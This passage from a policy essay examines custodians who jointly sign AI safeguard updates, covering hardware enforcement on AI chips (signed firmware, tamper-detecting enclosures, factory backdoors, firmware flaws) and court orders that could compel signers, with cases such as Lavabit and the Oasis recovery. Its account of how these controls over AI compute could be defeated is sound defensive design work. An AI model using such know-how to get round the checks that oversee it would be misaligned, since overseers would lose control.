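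Requiring four signatures for an extension makes this harder. Any group of four and any group of five from seven people share at least two members (4 + 5 − 7 = 2), so at least two custodians would have to sign both the new version and the extension. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

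Buterin's three-signature scheme makes a shutdown easy by design, so one could also easily happen by accident. If each body independently had a 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79%. If any four of seven signers could renew the permission each week, the same 1% would give a yearly chance of less than 1 in 50,000, but a deliberate pause would require four refusals instead of one.

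The better default depends on whether the signers want to protect a particular safeguard or keep the option of stopping AI altogether. Keeping that option requires permission that expires. The seven custodians only need to stop the company from loosening its safeguards, and permanent rules do that without giving three of them control over the whole business. The company should have its chips report to an outside auditor which version they are running, so that a refusal to install a repair becomes public.

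### The chip maker's keys

AI chips already run some software only if it carries the right signature. According to a description relayed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia fuses secret keys into its H100, a widely used AI chip, at manufacture. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature on its firmware, the basic software that operates the hardware. It can also report what it is running. But the manufacturer signs the firmware alone, not jointly with other parties.

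Control over the program that counts the custodians' signatures matters more than the threshold. If Nvidia could replace that program, the 5-of-7 rule would in effect be a 1-of-1 rule with Nvidia as the only custodian. The company using the chips could then ignore all seven people and try to persuade Nvidia. *Governable AI* has a similar weakness. It provides a separate key for signing the rule enforcement module but mentions M-of-N signing only for the rules, so whoever holds the module's key could install a module that ignores every rule. Replacing the software that checks signatures or enforces rules should require at least as many signatures as changing the rules themselves.

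In Aarne and Petrie's design, the guarantee processor accepts new firmware only from the approvers, whose public keys are installed during assembly. The manufacturer therefore has no control over updates, but it still controls production. A factory could install the wrong keys or add a backdoor. It could also keep copies of the secret keys that identify individual chips and use them to pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one.

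Aarne and Petrie want observers in the factories, independent tests of every guarantee processor, and a detailed inspection of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 altered devices past the other checks, the inspection would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one. The chance falls to about 10% with 100 altered devices and to 0.1% with one. The low chance of catching a few altered devices is a weakness because Aarne and Petrie say that compromising one device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

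Two rival states could instead each make a guarantee processor. Every enclosure would contain both, and the chip would work only when their outputs agreed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to break the rules. But this is a 2-of-2 arrangement, so either maker could sabotage the chip by making its own processor disagree.

### Keeping a state out of the enclosure

Seals and cameras can show an inspector whether someone has opened a device, but they can't enforce rules. An owner who no longer cares about getting caught could open the enclosure and remove the guarantee processor. To prevent this, the device has to disable the AI chip before the owner can reach the guarantee processor.

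Petrie and Aarne describe a possible design for a tamper-detecting enclosure around the chip. A fine wire mesh runs through the enclosure's walls, and cutting it changes an electrical measurement. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden temperature changes, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. If the sensors detect an attack, a capacitor can send a destructive surge through the chip, or a small charge of reactive material can burn it.

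Similar protection exists for much smaller devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and a firm called Private Machines had the highest rating under the US security standard for HSMs. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an attack had succeeded against an older IBM device. But an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through for cooling while keeping probes out. A false alarm would also destroy a very expensive chip.

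Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and that the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate. The protection an enclosure gives depends on that cost. If opening each chip took specialists a week, a state could unlock a few chips to run a stolen model but would struggle to unlock the tens of thousands needed to train a new one. A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because an attacker might use it on every chip at once.

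A moderately strong enclosure might be enough for the AI company's custodians if inspectors also visited the data centre, because a company has fewer resources than a state and more to lose if an employee reports it.

### Chips without the device

Even a perfect enclosure would not affect chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A programme that started in December 2026 would therefore finish between the middle of 2030 and late 2034.

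Those estimates are for developing new models, which takes far more chips than running an existing one. A server that has long been too slow for frontier training could still run a copy of the AI company's model without its pathogen filter. The protected chips would therefore have to keep the weights encrypted from the start of training.

A quicker route would be to replace a part that data centres can already swap. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which handles traffic between servers and can read the AI chip's memory. They think an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, which could be deployed in two to four years if integration went smoothly. But a card is easier to disconnect than a circuit inside the chip, and data-centre operators would have to cooperate.

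States could also leave the scheme by making chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be slow enough for others to notice, since no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. They propose a register of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for anything missing from it. This search would still be needed because the hardware only reduces the need to trust the owners of registered chips.

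### Power in the hands of the signers

The strongest political objection is that a device built to restrain AI developers gives those who sign its rules power over everyone who uses the chips. The signers could ban a rival's model, censor a subject or demand payment for the next licence. Aarne and Petrie accept that a global scheme could be abused in many ways.

Their main reply is that requiring signatures from many states prevents any one of them from imposing its politics. This works against new rules but not against extortion under expiring licences, because each additional state with a veto can threaten a shutdown by refusing to renew them. States that want protection from both dangers need signers who answer to different governments, along with either permanent rules or an easy way to extend the current ones.

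Another reply is to guarantee some uses whatever the signers do. A chip whose licence had expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset that always allowed small groups of chips to run any program, or allowed larger groups to run models already judged safe. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. But the signers could not revoke or correct these guarantees, so if a model approved as safe later turned out to help with pathogens, the chips would go on running it.

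Dalrymple originally wanted the rules to limit future rules, for instance by forbidding any update that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions, because engineers would have to define "backdoor" precisely in a program that nobody could ever correct. They also doubt that states would restrict themselves in this way.

Supporters also argue that the alternative may be worse. According to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, tight restrictions on access to AI can entrench inequalities of power, whereas chips that prove how their owners use them could be exported widely. Aarne and Petrie add that governments that come to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology will impose some kind of control anyway. That is plausible, but it supports having chips report their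 use more than letting outsiders switch them off.

Aarne and Petrie tend toward the same view on agreements between states. They model two rivals who can keep an agreement, worth 1 to each, or break it and race. Winning the race is worth 1.5, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth nothing to either. For a state that breaks the agreement first and then wins with probability p, the expected value is 1.5 × 0.9 × p. Breaking the agreement is better than keeping it only if this exceeds 1, so p must be above 74%.

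If chips only report what they do, the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating, so p stays fairly low. Enforced rules could raise p, because a state that secretly found a flaw could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, then refuse to sign the repair. But for the custodians of a pathogen filter, a report comes too late if the model has already given a dangerous answer.

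### Development up to late 2026

The flexHEG reports set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, in time for the big data centres planned for the late 2020s. Chips with the device built in will almost certainly miss that target. In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) divided feasibility into six problems and said that not all of them were solved. An early prototype monitors a chip's power consumption, which can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing, but it does not enforce jointly signed rules.

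No AI chip on sale appears to require signatures from a group of outsiders. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed licensing chips as a proposal and cited a source describing remote enforcement by hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) addresses who should control the licence. It proposes that the people affected by an AI agent decide at regular intervals whether it gets more computing time. Supporters and objectors spend a special currency, and the system adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who spend 4 units each count as (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who spends 36 counts as 36. The agent therefore gets its licence, even though the objector spent more than all the supporters together. The paper excludes catastrophic or irreversible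 harm from the scheme, which rules it out for the pathogen filter.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of the data entering and leaving a data centre, which would not require new AI chips. The recording device would use chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, so a factory cannot know in advance which circuit to sabotage. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips producing 200 million tokens (pieces of words) a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which equipment already on sale could handle. The device could help an auditor establish afterwards what the model had answered, but the company could still run the model without the custodians' signatures.

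## Court orders addressed to custodians

Software verifiers and chips cannot distinguish a voluntary signature from a court-ordered one. A court can order a custodian to disclose a key or share, to use it, to refrain from using it, or to keep the order secret. American courts have a usual legal instrument for each.

| Demand | Usual US instrument | Custodians who must obey under 5-of-7 | Effect on the signing gate |
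|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the key | Subpoena or search warrant | Five | The recipient can approve any file |
| Use the key | Injunction or All Writs Act order | Five | One file passes the check |
| Refrain from using it | Restraining order or injunction | Three | The current safeguard stays in force |
| Keep the demand secret | Non-disclosure order | Everyone who receives a demand | The other custodians cannot react |

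A subpoena orders someone to testify or to hand over documents and objects. If five of the AI company's custodians disclosed their signing keys, the recipient could approve files that nobody had written yet. A custodian whose key is in a hardware security module (HSM) may be unable to extract it, but investigators can get a warrant to seize the device.

An order to use a key is narrower because it can name a single file. If the custodian is a party to a lawsuit, the order would be an injunction, which requires a party to do something or stop doing it. For example, the company might sue the custodians who refused to sign its looser pathogen filter and ask a judge to make them do so. The company would probably lose if the contract left the decision to the custodians' judgment, because courts are reluctant to force anyone to perform personal services.

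The All Writs Act of 1789 lets a federal court issue the orders it needs to carry out its other decisions, including orders to people outside the lawsuit. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a judge could use the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two telephones. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was and whether the FBI could manage without help. Custodians could argue that their burden is heavier, because the telephone company lost little by helping, while a custodian who signs on demand no longer serves any purpose. A judge needs an existing case or warrant and cannot use the Act merely because the filter seems too strict.

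Courts have long ordered people to sign paper documents. In *Doe v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a suspect to sign a form permitting foreign banks to release his records. The form did not state that any accounts existed, so signing it did not count as testimony. If someone refuses to sign a deed, a federal judge can appoint another person to sign it with the same legal effect. A court can't replace a cryptographic signature this way, because a clerk's signature made without the custodians' keys would fail verification. The court has to pressure the custodians to sign or obtain their keys.

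An order not to act is easier to obtain, since a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the other side. Such an order would only delay a change to the pathogen filter, but it could stop the model if its chips run on 90-day licences that need five signatures. An injunction against the company also binds its agents and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with it, so it might apply to custodians who take instructions from the company.

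Secrecy orders are common when investigators want data from an email or cloud provider. The statute usually used for them covers providers of communications and computing services, and does not obviously cover a medical charity that holds a safeguard key. A witness who receives a federal grand jury subpoena may normally talk about it, but a judge could still seal the case and order silence on other grounds. If five custodians received secret orders, each might think they were the only one, and none would know that a quorum was already under orders.

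### Lavabit

Lavabit was an American email service with more than 400,000 users and a single owner, Ladar Levison. *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), the appeal court's opinion, gives the history of Lavabit's dispute with the FBI.

On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge ordered the email provider Lavabit to let the FBI install a device that would record the metadata of one user's emails, such as addresses and times, but not their contents. Court papers released in 2016 accidentally revealed that the account belonged to Edward Snowden, who had leaked NSA documents. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, told agents that he would not defeat his own system. A second order that day required him to provide the data unencrypted, and for the next eleven days he ignored the FBI's requests to discuss it.

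On 13 July Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or more often if his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and had no way to check what he supplied. On 16 July the district court issued a warrant for the encryption keys. Levison then let the FBI install its device, but the traffic was encrypted, so the device could not identify the suspect's messages. Lavabit used only five key pairs, one for each mail protocol, so a key used to decrypt the suspect's traffic could also decrypt every other user's.

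On 1 August the judge refused to cancel the warrant. He thought it reasonable to expect that the government would not collect other users' data, even though the keys would make that possible. Levison had until 5 p.m. the next day to hand over the keys. Just before the deadline he supplied them as an 11-page printout of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. On 5 August the court fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied the keys in a usable electronic format. He did so two days later and closed Lavabit, by which time the FBI had lost six weeks of data.

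Three appeal judges upheld the contempt finding against Lavabit in April 2014. They did not decide whether the government may demand such keys, as Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out. Levison had told the lower court in one sentence that handing over the keys would compromise all the secure communications on his network. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the statute did not authorise the demand, but the judges would not consider an argument he had failed to raise earlier, even though he had appeared without a lawyer at the July hearing. Judge Agee added that a company generally cannot appear in federal court without one.

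The same rule would apply to a university or a charity acting as a custodian. Levison's first hearing took place 18 days after the first order, so a custodian who starts looking for a lawyer when the order arrives may fail to raise arguments in time, and no later court will hear them.

Separate signing keys avoid Lavabit's main technical problem, because a demand for one custodian's key does not expose the others. The group can also replace a disclosed key if no order forbids it and five custodians can still sign a new list. It has to do this before anyone obtains five keys, because that person could also sign a new list and remove the two remaining custodians.

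### A state law against disclosure

Wyoming's legislature has tried to prevent courts from demanding private keys. Blockchain Commons' *Private Key Disclosure* reproduces a 2021 draft bill that would bar forcing anyone to disclose a private key in a civil, administrative or legislative proceeding in the state, unless the public key was unavailable or could not provide the necessary information. The bill passed in February 2023, by 31 votes to 0 in the Senate and 41 to 13 in the House, and was due to take effect that July if the governor signed it.

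The draft still let courts order someone to hand over the asset the key controls. Blockchain Commons, which campaigned for the bill, accepts that a court may order a person to use a key and punish them for refusing. It objects to forced disclosure of the key because court staff might lose or copy it, and because the same key may control things unrelated to the case. When several people control an asset together, disclosure can also harm those not involved in the lawsuit.

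A law of this kind would protect the AI company's custodians against the first demand but not the second. They would have to show that it covers a key used to approve safeguards, since the draft concerned keys that give access to a "digital asset, other interest or right". Such a law would not have helped Levison, because federal courts apply federal rules of privilege in criminal investigations. Some other states, including Oklahoma and Kentucky, have passed laws protecting people's right to hold their own keys, but that is different from protecting those keys from a court order.

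### Why the privilege against self-incrimination rarely helps

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case, but a custodian is usually not the suspect. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), taxpayers under investigation had given their accountants' working papers to their lawyers. The Supreme Court held that a demand addressed to the lawyers did not compel the taxpayers to do anything, so it did not violate their privilege against self-incrimination. For the same reason, an AI company under investigation could not invoke this privilege to stop a custodian from handing over a key. Corporations also do not have the privilege.

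In *Fisher*, the Court also recognised that handing something over can amount to testimony, because it confirms that the thing exists, that the person has it and that it is genuine. But in *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held by five votes to four that a man who owned and ran two companies could not use this argument to withhold their records, even though producing them might incriminate him, because he held them on the companies' behalf. However, the prosecution could not tell a jury that he had personally produced them.

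A charity's signing key would probably fall under the same rule, even if the director kept the smart card at home. A retired judge who served in a personal capacity would have a better claim, but only if producing the key might help to convict the judge, for instance in a bribery inquiry. Prosecutors could still demand the key by offering immunity, which bars them from using the evidence against the judge. American courts disagree about whether suspects must reveal their passwords, but the disagreement matters little to most custodians.

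### Contempt and impossibility

Courts enforce their orders through contempt proceedings. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, while civil contempt pressures a person to comply, usually through a daily fine or imprisonment that ends when they do. At $5,000 a day, the rate in the Lavabit case, a custodian who held out for 30 days would owe $150,000. A large university could pay that, but it might financially ruin an individual custodian, such as a retired judge.

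There are limits on how long a court can jail someone for disobeying an order. A federal statute caps the confinement of a witness who refuses to provide information at 18 months. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer, spent more than four years in jail for refusing to decrypt hard drives before an appeals court ruled in 2020 that the cap applied to him. The cap might not apply to a custodian who refuses to sign, since signing is not giving evidence. In a Pennsylvania divorce case, H. Beatty Chadwick spent 14 years in jail for failing to return $2.5 million, until a judge decided in 2009 that more jail would not make him comply. In England the maximum for contempt is generally two years.

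A signing threshold protects less against court orders than against theft. Suppose five of seven custodians must sign, a court orders all seven to do so, and each has an independent 20% chance of defying the order. The order fails only if at least three refuse, which has a probability of about 15%. An order not to sign succeeds if at least three obey, which has a probability of 99.5% under the same assumption. The real chances depend on how the custodians influence one another, because the first to give in may persuade the rest that resistance is pointless.

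A person who cannot comply with a court order is not in civil contempt, but they must produce evidence that they cannot. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man who refused to testify about missing company records, citing his privilege against self-incrimination, had not shown that he was unable to produce them. A custodian who has lost a key would therefore need device logs or a report made at the time of the loss. The court can order each custodian to contribute one signature, so it is no defence that nobody can produce five alone. Destroying a key after the order arrives would worsen the custodian's legal position. The law is less clear when custodians arrange in advance to be unable to comply, for instance by placing some of the keys abroad.

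### The Oasis order

The closest precedent for compelled signing by a group comes from a cryptocurrency theft. In February 2022 a hacker stole about 120,000 ether, then worth $325 million, from the blockchain bridge Wormhole. Jump Crypto, a trading firm involved in developing Wormhole, replaced the money. In January 2023 the hacker put much of the stolen ether into an account on Oasis, a service run by a private British company, according to DL News' *Wormhole hack recovery 'sets a very dangerous precedent' for DeFi*.

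Oasis offered a program that automatically managed its customers' deposits and loans. Customers who switched it on gave it control of their account, and any four of twelve key holders could replace it. Smith found from blockchain records that the hacker switched the program on nine minutes after opening the account (*Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter*).

On the evening of 16 February, a group of security researchers told Oasis that it could retrieve the money. Five days later, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to do so, and Oasis recovered the assets that day. Its statement, reproduced in Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million*, said the order required "all necessary steps" to recover them.

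1. Four key holders added an outside address, which apparently belonged to Jump, to the list of signers.
2. The group set the waiting period for changes to the program to zero.
3. It replaced parts of the program. The new parts moved the hacker's deposits and debts into accounts that the group controlled.
4. It restored the original program, transferred the accounts and removed the outside signer, who had been on the list for 1 hour and 53 minutes.

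An address linked to Jump then supplied about $78 million to pay off the hacker's loans. After that repayment, the recovery was worth around $140 million.

Oasis attributed its ability to do this to a previously unknown vulnerability in the key holders' access. BlockSec (2023), a blockchain security firm, examined the transactions and concluded instead that the key holders had used powers the system gave them by design, including the power to switch off the delay. BlockSec seems to be right, and its explanation should worry custodians more than a software flaw would. Oasis could have repaired a flaw, but a court could order the key holders to use these powers for as long as they had them.

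According to White's *The Oasis "counter-hack" and the centralization of defi*, the delay had lasted 30 minutes. It was supposed to give outsiders time to react to a bad change, but the same four signatures could change the program and remove the delay. White also thinks the key holders were probably all employees of the company. If so, a single order to the employer was enough to reach a quorum, although the 4-of-12 rule protected Oasis against a rogue employee.

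Oasis has not published the order. White infers from the short timetable that Oasis did not try to challenge it, and suspects that the company wanted an order to justify an unpopular action. Blockworks made the recovery public three days later, and Oasis released its statement 25 minutes after that report. The case is evidence that an English court will order a company to use its signing power against a customer, at least to recover stolen property, but it is little evidence of how a court would treat independent custodians who opposed such an order.

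The seven custodians would be harder to use in this way. They work for different organisations, so a court would need to bring at least five of them under its order. They cannot write a new filter or install it on the company's servers, so the company would have to prepare the file. But any five of them can sign a new list of custodians, a power that resembles the one at Oasis. A court could order them to add its nominee, who would then need only four others to approve a file. Changes to the list should therefore take effect after a fixed delay, perhaps 30 days, that no quorum can shorten.

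### Orders to leave things as they are

In 2026 a similar group, the Security Council of the Arbitrum network, received an order not to act. Arbitrum is built on the Ethereum blockchain, and the council's elected key holders can intervene in emergencies. After a theft from the Kelp DAO bridge on 18 April, the council froze about 30,000 of the stolen ether, worth roughly $71 million.

Twelve days later Charles Gerstein, a lawyer for families who had won American judgments against North Korea, posted the full text of a restraining notice on Arbitrum's public forum. The families treated the ether as North Korean property because they attributed the theft to that country's hackers. The notice prohibited any transfer of the ether and warned that disobedience was punishable as contempt (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). A federal court had authorised delivery by forum post. Bankless' *Arbitrum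 Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds* reported that the lawyers also mailed copies to council members, and that members might be personally liable if the ether moved.

ForkLog reported that the court documents classified Arbitrum's organisation as a general partnership. In a general partnership, each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. If a court viewed the seven custodians as partners, a claimant could pursue the richest of them for a decision the others made. Separate contracts, separate fees and a clause stating that each custodian acts alone would reduce that risk, though a court also looks at how people actually work together.

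In May, Judge Margaret Garnett changed the notice so that Arbitrum's members could vote on sending the money to Aave LLC without violating it. The freeze moved with the money and now bound Aave, according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. Custodians who receive a broad order can likewise ask the judge to narrow it, and may get an answer within weeks.

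The council's ability to move money has kept it in litigation. On 30 October 2026 it temporarily upgraded the network and, without the thief's key, took 8,425 ether from an address linked to the Binance theft, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written news report. By 1 December the Arbitrum Foundation had agreed in principle to a consent order in an Abu Dhabi court, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026).

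Some recipients of court orders want them. Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026) notes that firms holding the stolen money had asked for a formal legal basis before returning it. An order protects a holder who fears that someone else will claim the same money. It could also give a custodian an excuse to approve a change they would otherwise have to defend. The custody agreement should therefore require custodians to contest any order to sign unless their lawyer advises that they have no reasonable objection.

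### Technical assistance in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia have laws that require third parties to help investigators. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the police, with the necessary permission, demand that someone decrypt material the police have lawfully obtained or, in special circumstances, hand over the key. The Act defines a key as data that gives access "with or without other keys", so a share of a decryption key probably qualifies. Anyone who refuses faces up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. The demand can also include a secrecy requirement, and anyone who breaches it by warning someone faces up to five years.

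The same Act exempts keys intended only for electronic signatures, provided they have never been used for anything else. British custodians who only sign safeguard files should therefore be safe from this demand. Those who also hold shares of a key that decrypts the model's weights would not be, at least for those shares. Using the signing key for encryption would forfeit its exemption, which is a practical reason never to do so.

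Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires a telecommunications operator to stay able to assist with surveillance, including by removing encryption the operator has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator may not reveal it without permission. Amendments passed in 2024 bar operators from making certain changes to their systems while they contest a notice, and let the government require advance warning of changes that could hinder access. A custodian who only approves files is unlikely to count as an operator, though the company might.

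Since 2018, Australia's Telecommunications Act has applied to anyone whose service facilitates, or is incidental to, an electronic service with users in Australia. This could include custodians who approve a chatbot's safeguards. Agencies can request voluntary help, issue a notice ordering a provider to use abilities it already has, or, with ministerial approval, issue a notice ordering it to build new ones. The Act prohibits notices that would create a systemic weakness in electronic protection. Custodians could argue that loosening a filter for every user would create such a weakness, but the ban concerns forms of protection such as encryption and authentication, and a court might decide that a pathogen filter doesn't qualify. Disclosing a notice without authorisation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

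English civil courts can also issue orders against third parties without notice. In March 2026 a theft victim obtained an order requiring the cryptocurrency exchange Huobi to disclose information about stolen coins. According to Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders*, the court granted it without notice, although nobody appeared to accuse Huobi of taking part in the fraud.

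### Tulip Trading

Custodians may also be sued by people who claim the custodians had a duty to act. Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, said hackers had cut it off from bitcoin worth about £4 billion in 2021. It sued the developers who maintain the bitcoin software, arguing that they should write new code to return the coins. The heading of Judiciary UK's *COPA v Wright Judgment* (2024) lists sixteen defendants, most of them individuals.

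The High Court rejected the claim without a trial in March 2022, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in February 2023. Birss (2023), in *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors*, framed the question as whether developers might arguably owe duties to owners of the currency, including fiduciary duties, which require one person to act loyally in another's interests. According to Mayer Brown's *Stolen crypto* (2023), the court found it arguable that the developers were a well-defined group who made discretionary decisions about other people's property. Such a duty could realistically include writing code to move an owner's coins to safety.

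This meant only that the claim deserved a trial, and the trial never took place. In another case in March 2024, the High Court found that Wright was not the inventor of bitcoin, despite his claim to be. Tulip gave notice on 16 April that it was dropping its claim, according to Law360's *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024). As a result, no English court has decided whether the developers owed the duty.

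The seven custodians would be easier to identify than bitcoin's developers, since each has a contract and a key. But a fiduciary duty is less likely because they do not look after anyone's property. They would be more exposed to a negligence claim, perhaps if an answer that the old filter would have blocked contributed to someone's injury. A hospital might sue over a refusal, though it would struggle to show that the custodians had a duty to provide it with a looser filter. Giving the custodians more powers would make it easier for a claimant to argue that they should have used them.

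### What to settle before an order arrives

Custodians should only be able to approve or reject a file that the company proposes. A court cannot order them to write a patch, move money or install software if they lack the means. They also need a way to replace lost keys and departing colleagues, but the fixed delay would prevent anyone from using that power immediately.

The agreement should set out how custodians decide. It might require each of them to test a change, consider specified risks and sign only if they believe the change is acceptable. A judge who ordered an objecting custodian to sign would then be ordering them to make a statement they believed to be false. American custodians could argue that this violates their freedom of speech, although no court appears to have decided the point for a safeguard signature. The criteria should require judgement. If the agreement instead required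 a signature whenever a filter passed 95% of its tests, the company could show that the filter had passed and ask the court to enforce the contract, leaving custodians with no more say than the agencies had in the Clipper programme.

Each custodian should promise to tell the others within a day of receiving any demand, unless the law forbids it. Custodians could also state at every quarterly session that they have received no secret orders, so that a missing statement would serve as a warning. Courts have not settled whether omitting the statement can violate a secrecy order, or whether a judge could require a custodian to keep making it after it becomes false. The public log is a more dependable safeguard. Even if all the custodians were barred from speaking, outsiders could see that a new version had five signatures but no published explanation.

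A change that loosens a safeguard should also take effect only after fourteen days, except under the narrow emergency procedure. Oasis recovered the money on the day of the order, and Levison surrendered his keys two days after the court imposed the fine. The delay would give lawyers time to ask a higher court to suspend an order, and custodians time to withdraw their approval if the court agreed. The verifier would have to enforce the delay and accept withdrawals, because otherwise the custodians' signatures would be final once given.

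The custodians need lawyers who are ready to act immediately. The company should pay for them in advance through the same kind of trust that pays the custodians' fees, because the company may be the party asking for the order. The seven custodians can share legal research, but each should have a lawyer who has no duty to the others, since one custodian may want to settle while another wants to appeal. The trust should cover appeals and the cost of complying with an order. It may not be able to cover contempt fines, because a court could refuse to let anyone else pay them, so custodians need to know how much of the risk is their own before they accept the job.

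## Custodians in several countries

A court order has little force against someone the court cannot reach, so placing custodians in different countries limits what any one country can compel. Suppose a country can make at most j of the n custodians obey. It needs t signatures to force an approval, so it fails if j ≤ t − 1. It needs n − t + 1 refusals to block an approval, so it fails if j ≤ n − t. The group is safe from both if j is no larger than the smaller of t − 1 and n − t.

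| Rule | Limit per country against forced approval (t − 1) | Limit per country against forced blockage (n − t) | Fewest countries that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 0 | Impossible |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 9-of-12 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The AI company's seven custodians must therefore be spread across at least four countries, with no more than two in each. If the company worried only about forced approvals, two countries would be enough, with four custodians in one and three in the other. This split gives no protection if the two governments cooperate, though it is tempting because a blockage leaves the existing safeguards in force.

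Under a 5-of-7 rule with two custodians in each of three countries and one in a fourth, two allied governments can compel three or four custodians, enough to block a change but not to approve one. Any three of the governments can force an approval, because they can compel at least five custodians. A 4-of-7 rule spread over three countries is weaker, since any two governments together have a quorum. With a 5-of-7 rule and one custodian in each of seven countries, four governments together could not force an approval, but the group would need lawyers who understood seven legal systems.

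Vacancies also weaken the arrangement. While one of the seven seats is empty, two refusals are enough to block a change, so a country with two custodians can block one on its own.

### Links to a second country

The rule depends on how many custodians a country can compel, which may be more than the number who live there. Suppose the company has chosen its seven custodians as follows.

| Custodian | Home | Link to the United States |
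|---|---|---|
| Auditing firm | United States | Based there |
| Civil-liberties group | United States | Based there |
| Retired judge | Britain | American citizen |
| First university | Britain | None |
| Medical charity | Switzerland | Main bank account in New York |
| Standards body | Switzerland | None |
| Second university | Japan | Backup of its key with an American cloud provider |

Two custodians live in the United States. If their other links to the country are also counted, the United States may be able to pressure five custodians or obtain their keys, which is enough for a quorum.

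American courts can subpoena citizens who live abroad. In the 1920s Harry Blackmer, an oil executive who had moved to France, ignored two subpoenas to testify in a criminal trial connected with the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. The court fined him $60,000, which it could collect from his property in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1932. The current statute also covers documents and objects, so a court could demand the retired judge's smart card.

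A foreigner can come under a court's power by visiting the place where it has jurisdiction. In *Burnham v. Superior Court* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that California could hear a case against a New Jersey man who was served with court papers during a short visit. A custodian who attends a conference in San Francisco takes the same risk. The medical charity is exposed even if it sends no one, because a court that has power over it can collect fines from the New York account.

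A court in a country where an organisation has a branch may demand material that the organisation holds elsewhere. In the early 1980s a grand jury served a subpoena on the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held in the Cayman Islands. The bank replied that Cayman secrecy law prevented it from complying. A court fined it $25,000 a day, for a total of $1,825,000, and an appeals court upheld the fines in 1984. A Canadian auditing firm with an office in Miami could face the same demand for a key kept in Toronto. A court can also order a parent company to obtain material from a subsidiary it controls.

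Cloud storage creates a link even if the custodian has no office, money or staff in the country. In 2013 American investigators got a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft challenged it. Congress settled the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The Japanese university can defeat such a demand by encrypting its backup with a key the provider does not have, or by keeping the backup in its own safe.

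The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to make agreements with other countries that let each side's investigators send orders directly to providers in the other. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Since August 2026, a European Union regulation has let prosecutors in one member state demand data from a provider in another, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers service providers and probably not custodians, but placing custodians in two EU countries still separates them less than the placement rule assumes, at least for cloud backups.

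The key's location matters as much as the person's. ICANN has foreign officers, but the key they help to guard never leaves its two American sites. The company should therefore count each custodian once for every country that could reach them, their device or their backups. If the charity moves its money and the university moves its backup, three custodians remain within American reach. That is still one too many for the 5-of-7 limit, so the company would also have to replace the retired judge or one of the two American organisations.

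### How an order crosses a border

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular person or organisation. A court that has it can order that person or organisation to act anywhere in the world. An American court has it over a company in any dispute if the company is incorporated or headquartered in the court's state. It may also have it over a foreigner in a dispute that arises from the foreigner's dealings in that state.

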